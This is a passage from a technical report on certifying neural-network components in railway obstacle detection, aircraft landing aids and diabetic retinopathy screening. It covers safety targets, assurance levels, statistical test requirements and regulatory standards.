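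The prototype had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train, such as trees, rocks and cars. One network marked the rails in the camera picture so that the system could distinguish a person on the track from one on the path beside it. Other networks detected people and large obstacles, and fusion software combined their results with lidar data. To balance missed obstacles against false alarms, the software sometimes accepted a detection from one sensor and sometimes required several to agree. The system only tracked objects in the outer zone, prepared to react to those in the warning zone, and reacted to those in the danger zone.

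Test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange, so the partners built a virtual test field. It tests individual components and the combined system with real and synthetic data. Whenever someone changes a neural network, the development process is meant to repeat the tests and update the affected parts of the safety case.

For the argument itself, the partners listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels in the training data. For each concern, engineers divide the problem into parts, write a verifiable requirement, and choose a measurement or countermeasure to provide the evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates this method on the network that marks the rails. For wrong labels, the evidence included manual inspections, automatic checks and experiments on how label quality affects the network.

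The method shows where evidence is missing. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare situations, uncertainty in the network's results, and changes in the data during operation. The first of these also weakens the evidence from the virtual test field.

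### What the assessors found

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the prototype did not yet meet its functional requirements, especially the detection range of 600 metres. The evidence was also less mature than for conventional software. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle but wants the developers to apply it more completely, above all when they claim that a safety measure is effective.

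TÜV Rheinland reached a similar verdict. According to Röhrig, initial tests showed that the prototype did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, and the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds was not always convincing. Röhrig also questions whether the tests were representative and statistically significant, which directly affects the 1 per cent limit.

The assessors were sceptical about redundancy too. Siemens Mobility's report presents separate detection paths, with and without AI, as a central principle of the design. Röhrig writes that the project considered such paths but did not implement them, and that it remained unclear whether combining the components improved performance.

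Neither the developers nor the assessors examined the software tools used for training. An error these tools introduce into a network is harder to find than one in code that a programmer can read.

The assessment also revealed a problem that EN 50129 does not cover. Testers may find a dangerous failure that the developers cannot fix without creating new ones. The partners added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report for such cases. An assessor then has to judge whether a known, unfixed weakness is acceptable. Röhrig expects this kind of expert judgement to replace much of the usual checking against rules.

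### A human driver or an absolute rate

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, sums up the project's safety target as "overall as good as driver". The trade journal Eisenbahningenieur (2025) likewise expects obstacle sensors to perform at least as well as a human driver. Gleirscher and colleagues instead start from an absolute hazard rate, which leads to a different limit. If a train runs 5,000 hours a year, meets one obstacle in that time and has a 1 per cent chance of missing it, the hazard rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the limit Gleirscher and colleagues use. This detector is on the edge of SIL 2 when rated by failures per demand, but only SIL 1 when rated by its hourly hazard rate.

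An earlier German project, ATO-Risk, has not settled which SIL is required. Gleirscher and colleagues cite it to support SIL 3 as the strictest level needed, while Meller and colleagues say it confirmed SIL 2. Both readings are possible because ATO-Risk also described conditions under which a lower level might be enough. Röhrig adds that its risk analysis did not fully fit safe.trAIn, partly because it counted periodic checks as a safeguard, and these do little against systematic errors.

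The legal case for the human benchmark rests on Regulation 402/2013, which allows comparison with a system already in use. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that a driver can serve as this reference system. The reference must have an acceptable safety record, and its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. The paper treats an ordinary colour camera as similar enough to the human eye. A system with other sensors needs further justification, but the paper still recommends measuring human performance for it.

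It is difficult to establish how well drivers perform. Meller and colleagues use an error probability of 1 per cent from a 1993 dissertation by Hinzen. Driver performance looks much worse in accident data. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of one European region, which found that drivers avoided about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and about 12 per cent across all conditions.

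These figures do not contradict each other, because a driver can notice an obstacle and still be unable to stop. Tagiew and Balaji collect median distances at which drivers detected obstacles:

| Obstacle | Source | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| person in a safety jacket, by day | German field tests | 400 m |
| car, by day | German field tests | 300 m |
| person without a safety jacket, by day | German field tests | 240 m |
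| person or car, at night | German field tests | under 60 m |
| fallen rock | Japanese accident records | 30 m |

If a train brakes at 1 m/s², a driver who sees a person 240 metres ahead can stop in time only when travelling at about 79 km/h or less. At 60 metres, the limit is about 39 km/h. Much of a railway's safety therefore comes from keeping people and objects off the track.

Tagiew and Balaji also present 711 new measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which appeared about 800 metres ahead. The data include reaction times for different speeds, sizes and contrasts, but the cleaned dataset does not include the number of cubes drivers missed, so it cannot confirm the 1 per cent figure. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, and on some routes they met eight in about half an hour. On a real line,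 a driver may see nothing unusual for months and pay less attention.

An absolute rate avoids these uncertainties and doesn't base the machine's standard on a driver's poor night vision. But it could also bar a detector that would prevent more collisions than the drivers it replaced. The human benchmark avoids that outcome, provided that driver and detector are compared on the same obstacles. Comparing a detector's recall on test pictures with an error probability from 1993 does not meet this condition. A better test would run the detector on trains that still have drivers and compare when each detects the same obstacle.

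Both benchmarks also need more than a single average detection rate, because an average could hide frequent misses at night. Requirements should state the obstacle's size and contrast, the lighting, and the distance, which should depend on the train's speed.

Lower speeds make either benchmark easier to meet. AutomatedTrain, a later German project, is developing driverless shunting and parking of trains. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 25 km/h stops in about 24 metres, so its detector does not need a range of 600 metres. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail digitalisation programme, the train will not restart automatically after a stop. Staff in a control centre will decide what to do, because humans can currently assess the situation faster and more reliably.

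## Neural networks in aircraft: assurance levels and evidence about learning

Aviation rules, like railway rules, set numerical targets for dangerous failures. The strictest target, one failure in a billion flight hours, is far beyond what anyone can show by testing a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore want to start by using neural networks in less critical functions, and they ask developers for evidence about how a network was trained as well as about the finished product.

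Both agencies have worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed a camera-based landing aid. Its work with EASA produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a development process for neural networks. According to Daedalean, a joint project with the FAA flight-tested the landing aid and examined whether the same process could satisfy the FAA.

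In a simplified version of such an aid, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Ordinary software then uses the runway's known size to calculate how far the aircraft has strayed from its approach path.

### From the effect of a failure to an assurance level

Engineers who follow ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, first ask what would happen if a function failed. A companion document, ARP4761, describes the analysis. (Europe publishes the two as ED-79 and ED-135.) The severity of the effect determines a probability target and a design assurance level (DAL), aviation's counterpart to the SIL. For large passenger aircraft, the values are:

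| Effect | Example with the landing aid | Target per flight hour | DAL | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor | the display goes blank on a clear day | below 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| major | the guidance is wrong in cloud, and the pilot notices and climbs away | below 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| hazardous | wrong guidance leads to a crash landing that seriously injures a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
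| catastrophic | the autopilot follows wrong guidance into the ground | below 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

A fifth level, E, is for failures that do not affect safety. The objectives in the last column come from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, published in Europe as ED-12C. Each objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, such as that the code complies with its requirements. DO-254 (ED-80) is the equivalent standard for electronic hardware.

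The level depends on how the crew uses the aid. Level D may be enough if the pilot only glances at it in clear weather, but the same network would need level A if it steered an airliner through fog. The level also depends on the aircraft. For light aircraft with a single piston engine, US guidance relaxes the target for catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁶ and accepts level C. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could cause a loss of control. A low DAL can therefore mean that few people are at risk rather than that a failure would be harmless.

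As with railway SILs, engineers calculate probabilities only for random hardware faults. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, so developers have to measure a trained network's errors separately.

### Objectives that a trained network cannot meet

Suppose the landing aid must, from 3 kilometres away, locate the start of the runway to within 5 metres sideways. If each camera pixel covers 0.02 degrees, 5 metres at that distance is about five pixels, so the network must place each corner within five pixels of its true position.

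With ordinary software, engineers would split this requirement into more detailed ones until a reviewer could trace every line of code back to the 5 metres. With a network, this process stops at the five pixels because, according to the FAA, the learned network takes the place of the lower-level requirements.

Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. It is meant to expose code that no requirement called for, and the branch coverage used for cars is one form of it. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test of a network can reach 100 per cent coverage. The measure is therefore as uninformative here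 as it was for the traffic-sign reader.

The FAA also raises a problem with failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Engineers may not be able to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which would keep them from listing it.

DO-178C requires neither detailed tracing nor structural coverage at level D, so it is the easiest level to start with. Collins Aerospace started there with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company and the FAA agreed on the evidence through an "issue paper", the agency's procedure for settling a novel question on one project. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, documented the training data and process, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for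 Collins, present the case as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. The case is only modest evidence for that claim, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation and level D avoids the hardest objectives.

### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the failed objectives with learning assurance. Developers must take planned, systematic steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and show that the model performs at the specified level, including on new data and under disturbance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, forming a W.

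For the landing aid, the developer starts by defining the operational design domain, which might be daytime approaches to paved runways between 800 and 3,000 metres long, from 5 kilometres out, in visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The developer then derives data requirements from it, such as the number of different runways, the range of sun angles and the accuracy of the labels. If labellers often misplace the corners in the training images by six pixels, nobody can use their labels to check a five-pixel limit.

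The developer then divides the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set for the final measurement. Records of the data, settings and software behind each version let an investigator reconstruct how it was produced. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training software, and a developer who wants credit for that software as evidence must qualify it.

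After training, the network moves to the aircraft's computer, which may use weights rounded to eight bits where the training server used more precise arithmetic. Rounding can shift the predicted corners, so the developer must document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour, for example by replaying the test pictures on the aircraft's processor. If that processor later changes in any way, the developer must analyse which evidence still holds.

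EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation, one for engineers and auditors, who need enough insight to investigate errors, and one for pilots, who need to know when to rely on the guidance. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain the network's internal logic.

### The draft standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard based on the same W. Its EUROCAE number is ED-324 and its SAE number is ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it leaves ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 in place and fills the gap between them. It treats the network and the data processing around it as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent". In the landing aid, this would include the software that crops and scales each picture and the network that marks the corners.

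The first issue of the standard covers only DAL C and below, and only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service. Engineers must still assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. It also excludes human factors and information security, which separate aviation rules cover.

ED-324 is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from the public that August. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and still lists the document as a draft, with a committee meeting planned for 7 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. Until ED-324 is published, an audit plan that refers to it should name the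 draft version.

### A European rulebook and American case law

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which doesn't. ED-324 covers only supervised learning, so a developer who trains a network without labels could fall under the proposed rules without a matching standard to follow. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to limit at first how critical the functions AI performs may be.

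Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA decides applications one by one, using special conditions based on its concept papers.

The FAA has taken the opposite approach, learning from individual projects before writing general guidance. In its roadmap, first issued in 2024, it expects the existing regulations to be adequate for a network that no longer changes in service. These regulations apply to any technology, requiring that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures cause no unacceptable hazard. In the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, by contrast, the authorities start from the position that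 two similarly general paragraphs in the specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning.

This disagreement matters less to an auditor than it seems, because the FAA also considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware insufficient for learned systems. Either view therefore requires agreement on new evidence. A manufacturer that wants to sell the landing aid in both the United States and Europe may have to produce two sets of evidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

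### Choosing the tests

EASA's objectives specify the properties a developer must demonstrate, but not the tests for demonstrating them. To find suitable tests, the agency managed the two-year research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and Numalis examined how to show that data represent the operating domain, that a model generalises to new data, and that both the model and the learning algorithm are robust.

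The partners tried methods on aviation use cases, assessed some that could serve as evidence, and combined them in a general development pipeline. EASA used the first findings in its 2024 concept paper. The work has not yet produced an official list of accepted methods. The 2026 paper *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. An auditor therefore has to judge what each method can establish about the product.

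Coverage of the operating domain is the easiest property to count. Suppose a developer describes a landing approach by six parameters, such as distance, sun angle and runway length, and divides each into five ranges, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 tests can include every pair of ranges from different parameters, so a claim of "full pairwise coverage" may rest on very few images. Those tests would include a low sun with a short runway and a low sun with wet asphalt, but might never combine all three. Covering every combination of ranges from three parameters takes at least 125 tests.

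A dataset with an image for each of the 15,625 combinations would still miss anything the six parameters leave out. For example, a straight road beside the runway might confuse the network more than any sun angle. Coverage figures help identify missing data but cannot establish that the list of parameters is complete.

Stability tests measure the effect of small changes. To test the learning algorithm, developers can remove a few of the training pictures, train again and see whether the corners move. If they move by 20 pixels, the result depended heavily on chance. To test the trained network, developers can brighten a picture slightly or add camera noise. Robustness tests use harsher conditions, such as a dirty lens or a partly hidden runway.

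Mathematical analysis can sometimes replace sampling. For a given picture, a formal method might prove that no brightness change of up to 2 per cent moves any corner the network marks by more than two pixels. The proof covers every change in that range, which no number of trials could do. But it applies only to that picture and small variations of it, and it doesn't establish that the corners are in the right place. A network that consistently marked a taxiway instead of the runway could still satisfy it.

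### What a generalisation bound can prove

EASA's objective LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data it was measured with. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If a network has a true error rate e and the observed rate in n independent samples is ê, then

P(|ê − e| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left-hand side is the probability that the observed rate is wrong by at least ε. To keep it to at most δ, the developer needs

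n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate within 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The numerator is 7.601 and the denominator is 0.0002, which gives 38,005 samples after rounding up. If the landing aid gave wrong guidance in 0.4 per cent of them, the developer could claim that the true rate is at most 1.4 per cent.

The samples must be independent, as in the baler's trials, so it is safer to count each approach as one sample, however many pictures the camera takes. A test aircraft that flew ten approaches a day would then need more than ten years to collect enough.

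The network must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. If the developers try 1,000 versions on the same samples and keep the best, one of them may look good by luck. Dividing δ by 1,000 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 72,544 samples. A developer who wants a bound from the training data must allow for every network that training could have produced. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the same correction requires about 111 billion samples. More refined bounds use measures of a network's complexity to reduce this number, but a separate test set remains the simpler evidence. Each retraining that responds to the test results makes the test set less independent of the network, which weakens it as evidence.

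Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for rare errors because it holds for any error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance variation is greatest. The required sample grows with 1/ε², so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The zero-failure formula used for the baler is far more economical. Suppose that each flight lasts two hours and ends in one landing, so that a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows one dangerous error in 50,000 landings. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the formula gives:

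| Effect | Dangerous errors allowed | Landings needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| minor | 1 in 500 landings | about 3,450 |
| major | 1 in 50,000 | about 345,000 |
| hazardous | 1 in 5 million | about 35 million |
| catastrophic | 1 in 500 million | about 3.5 billion |

A developer can cover the first row with test flights and recorded approaches, and might attempt the second with simulation if the images are realistic enough. The last row is equivalent to more than 80 years of the world's airline flights.

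According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard ED-324 emphasises the development process over the network that ends up in the aircraft. The agency wants requirements and evidence for six properties of the deployed model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. The FAA has the stronger case for functions at level D, where direct measurement is practical and a well-documented process can still produce a poor network. At higher levels, measurement falls far short of showing that a network meets the target, so the safety argument has to rely more on evidence about the process. But nobody has shown how much a sound training process lowers the probability of a dangerous error, so this evidence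 cannot simply close the gap of a thousand or a million times between what measurement can show and what the target requires.

### Architecture and monitoring

Engineers can narrow the gap by not relying on the network alone. Suppose that tests limit dangerous guidance to 1 in 1,000 approaches, and that a monitor compares the guidance with satellite navigation and blanks the display when they disagree. A blank display usually has a milder effect than a wrong one. The system meets the major target of 1 in 50,000 if the monitor misses no more than 1 in 50 of the network's dangerous errors. By the zero-failure formula at 99.9 per cent confidence, the network needs 6,905 approaches without a dangerous error, and the monitor has to catch 342 such errors in a row. That looks like much less testing than 345,000 landings.

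The 342 errors are hard to obtain. A network that errs once in 1,000 approaches would need about 342,000 approaches to produce them naturally, which removes the saving. Testers can instead provoke errors with doctored pictures or a misaligned camera, but then they have to show that the monitor would detect errors in service equally well. To meet the target for catastrophic failures, the monitor could miss only 1 in 500,000 errors.

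The choice of monitor also affects when the aid is useful. A monitor that depends on satellite navigation has no reference when someone jams the signal, which is when a pilot would most want a camera-based aid. A monitor that examines the same camera picture as the network keeps working during jamming, but glare could mislead both. Averaging over successive pictures removes brief errors but does little against glare that lasts for the whole approach.

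In EASA's view, a monitor does not lower the network's assurance level either. ARP4754 normally lets engineers develop an element to a lower level if a sufficiently independent element protects against its failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not give a machine-learning component this reduction merely because it is part of a larger system. A fully automatic landing system for airliners that relies on a neural network is therefore still not possible under the current guidance, even if a conventional level A monitor supervises the network.

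### What the authorities still exclude

Neither agency is ready to approve a landing aid that keeps adjusting its weights in flight. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which change as they operate. An authority can assess a learned system before approving it, but a learning system could change within a day of being tested and perform worse. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, for instance for recurrent certification. The manufacturer may still use pictures from aircraft in service to train an update on the ground, provided each new version goes through safety assurance.

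Neural networks also still cannot be approved at Levels A and B in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues found that the ED-324 committee had not agreed even on initial guidance for those levels. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is closer to acceptance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which the human user may be absent, and it took comments until 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish, by the end of June 2027, its own analysis of what ED-324 would need for reinforcement learning.

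## Screening for diabetic eye disease: performance goals agreed with the medical regulator

A single clinical trial can often check the performance goals for medical screening, whereas aviation's strictest failure-rate targets are too low to confirm by testing. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a trial with 900 patients. It was the first authorised system in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, IDx, had discussed the performance goals with the FDA beforehand.

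Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is software that lets a family doctor's practice screen for the condition. A member of staff takes two pictures of each eye, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to rescreen in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. If the pictures are too poor, the software gives no result.

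### The trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same patients with a different camera, plus a scan of retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results, and their grades served as the reference standard. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

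The trial had both a grade and a software result for 819 patients. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others. In the trial's statistical model, sensitivity, the share of diseased patients detected, was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Specificity, the share of other patients cleared, was 90.7 per cent (88.3 to 92.7). The raw specificity was 89.5 per cent, which the model corrects because the trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

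An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the reference standard. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same pictures as the software, whereas the readers in the trial used better pictures that showed more than twice as much of the retina. An auditor therefore needs a description of the reference standard to interpret a sensitivity figure.

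### Point estimate or lower confidence limit

The published goals were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. Specificity meets its goal even at the lower end of the confidence interval. The sensitivity estimate of 87.2 per cent is above its goal, but the lower confidence limit of 81.8 per cent is below it.

The trial still succeeded under its statistical plan, because the data only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The planners used the higher figures to work out how many patients to recruit. If a system's true sensitivity is 85 per cent, a trial with 149 diseased patients has about an 85 per cent chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 75 per cent. If the lower confidence limit had to exceed 85 per cent, the same system would pass only about one time in 40.

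With 198 diseased patients, a system must detect about 161 to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 per cent, and about 179 to rule out 85 per cent. IDx-DR detected 173, which is enough to rule out 75 per cent but not 85 per cent. The trial is good evidence that the true sensitivity is above about 81 per cent, a weaker claim than "the system met its goal of 85 per cent" suggests.

### Patients without a result

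Of the 852 patients with a completed grade, 96.1 per cent received a result from IDx-DR, and 33 did not because their pictures were poor. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same percentage but lists 38 patients without a result. Almost a quarter of patients needed eye drops to widen their pupils before the software accepted their pictures.

The published sensitivity leaves out ten patients who had the disease, among the 33 without a test result. The right figure depends on what clinics do with such patients. Counting the ten as missed lowers sensitivity to 173 of 208, or 83.2 per cent, but the label tells clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result. If clinics refer all 33, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease reach a specialist, or 88.0 per cent. The referrals would also include the 23 patients without the disease, which lowers specificity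 from 89.5 to 86.3 per cent.

Another 40 patients had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which every missing grade contradicted the software. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7 per cent, with a lower limit of 76.7 per cent, which only just rules out 75 per cent.

### How the goals were justified

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the goals reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, judged by the same grading scale. These results support allowing a system with 85 per cent sensitivity, but do not explain why the goal was 85 rather than 80 or 90.

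The FDA weighed benefits against risks qualitatively. A false positive sends a patient to an examination they should have every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but the disease progresses slowly, and the next screening offers another chance to find it.

If the software misses a patient once, it will probably miss that patient again at the next screening unless the disease has visibly changed. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable set of pictures gave the same result. Two screenings in a row would overlook only about 1.6 per cent of diseased patients if misses were independent, so the true figure is probably higher.

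### From one authorisation to rules for later devices

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo procedure, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable predecessor on the market. The decision created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and special controls that every later device of that type must meet. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added them to the federal regulations.

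The current text of eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* requires a manufacturer to analyse hazards, including cyber security risks, and to test the device clinically under the expected conditions of use. The manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, and must justify treating several images of one patient as independent. It must also measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, train users and test the effect of the training, and define which technical changes could affect safety.

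None of these controls sets a numerical limit. Instead, later makers use the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted in 2018 that IDx-DR could serve as a predicate. IDx-DR's trial results thus became an informal benchmark. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven clearances since then, for new versions of IDx-DR and three competitors: EyeArt (2020), AEYE-DS (2022) and iPredict-DR (July 2026).

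### How later devices have performed

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS, which needs only one picture per eye. Several authors work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

| Trial | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | desktop | 87% (82–91) | 91% (88–93) |
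| AEYE-1 | desktop | 93% (83–97) | 91% (88–94) |
| AEYE-2 | handheld | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-3 | handheld | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) |

The goals in AEYE-1 were 82 per cent for sensitivity and 87 per cent for specificity, and the lower confidence limits for both exceeded them. The published percentages correspond to 53 detections among 57 diseased patients, and one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity limit from 83.3 to 81.1 per cent, below the goal. The sensitivity intervals for AEYE-DS and IDx-DR overlap widely, so the trials do not establish that AEYE-DS, the newer system, is better at finding the disease.

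Even if a system's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its positive results will be correct in clinics where fewer patients have the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24 per cent of patients had the disease, and 73 per cent of positive results were correct. In AEYE-1, 12.3 per cent of patients had the disease. At that rate, only about 54 per cent of IDx-DR's positive results would be correct.

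Results vary more in studies outside the makers' own trials. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, by Lee and colleagues (2021), compared seven algorithms from five companies on retinal images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51 to 86 per cent. The companies remained anonymous, so buyers cannot match the results to products. In England, EyeArt detected 95.7 per cent of referable disease in 30,405 screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. That figure is not directly comparable with those from the American trials, because English graders supplied the reference and used a different threshold for referral.

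It is also unclear how much these systems are used. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work on a competing product, put the first two systems' share of US screenings at less than 0.1 per cent.

### The standards behind the file

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to health and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then reduces each risk, first through the design, then through protective measures and finally through warnings. It must also judge whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable.

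For retinal screening, a hazard analysis might describe a false negative that delays treatment until the patient loses some sight. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 people screened have the disease, and that 1 in 100 missed patients permanently loses some sight before the next screening. A maker that accepts at most one such loss per 10,000 screenings then needs a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent. As with the baler, the result depends on an estimate, in this case the share of missed patients who lose sight. The published reasons for IDx-DR's goals include no such calculation.

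AAMI 34971, a companion guide from a US medical technology association, applies the same process to machine learning. It also covers hazards such as unrepresentative training data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that change after release.

IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle and sorts software into three safety classes. Software belongs in class A if its failure cannot lead to unacceptable risk, class B if failure could cause non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Permanent loss of sight is a serious injury, so a screening system belongs in class C unless measures outside the software reduce the risk enough. A higher class requires more detailed design and testing. Unlike the trial, the classification takes the software's failure as given and depends only on what would follow.

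The third kind of document is a list of ten principles for good machine learning practice. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published it in 2021, and an international forum of regulators issued its own version in 2025. The principles set no pass limits, but they include keeping training and test data independent, choosing test patients who represent the intended population, testing the human and the software together, and monitoring the system in use.

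An auditor can connect these documents to tests in the retinal files:

| Possible failure | Norm that calls for a test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| a report reaches the wrong patient | IEC 62304, special controls | tests of software units, their connections and the whole system |
| one group receives worse results | AAMI 34971, good practice principles | error rates by age, sex and ethnicity |
| a different camera changes the result | special controls | repeated pictures of the same patients |
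| a novice takes unusable pictures | ISO 14971, special controls | trials with newly trained users |

### Subgroups, cameras and users

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but this does not establish that the system performed equally well across groups. Black patients made up 28 per cent of those analysed. If they made up the same share of the 198 patients with the disease, their sensitivity was measured on about 56 people, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian.

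Black patients made up 47 per cent of the 73 people left out of the analysis because they had no usable comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between this group and the patients analysed, but a simple test comparing the percentage of Black patients in each group suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 1,000 times. An auditor should ask whether the camera or the reference procedure failed more often for Black patients. Cataracts are one possible explanation, since clouded or ungradable lenses were far more common among the 73.

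The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a single camera model, the Topcon NW400. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) recommends testing medical AI on different hardware, because a network can learn features of the camera along with features of the disease. In the repeat study of 24 patients, three operators used two NW400 cameras and 99.6 per cent of results agreed, but this is little evidence of how consistent the results would be on other models. For AEYE-DS, results from different operators agreed 95 per cent of the time on the handheld camera and 98 per cent on the desktop one.

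To test for user error, IDx set a goal that previously untrained operators should obtain four usable pictures from at least 80 per cent of patients, and they did so for 96 per cent. The maker of AEYE-DS also watched about 15 novices use each camera after training and a one-hour break. A test with 15 users will probably reveal a common mistake but miss a rare one. A mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once, compared with 26 per cent for a mistake that one in 50 makes.

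### Retraining under a change control plan

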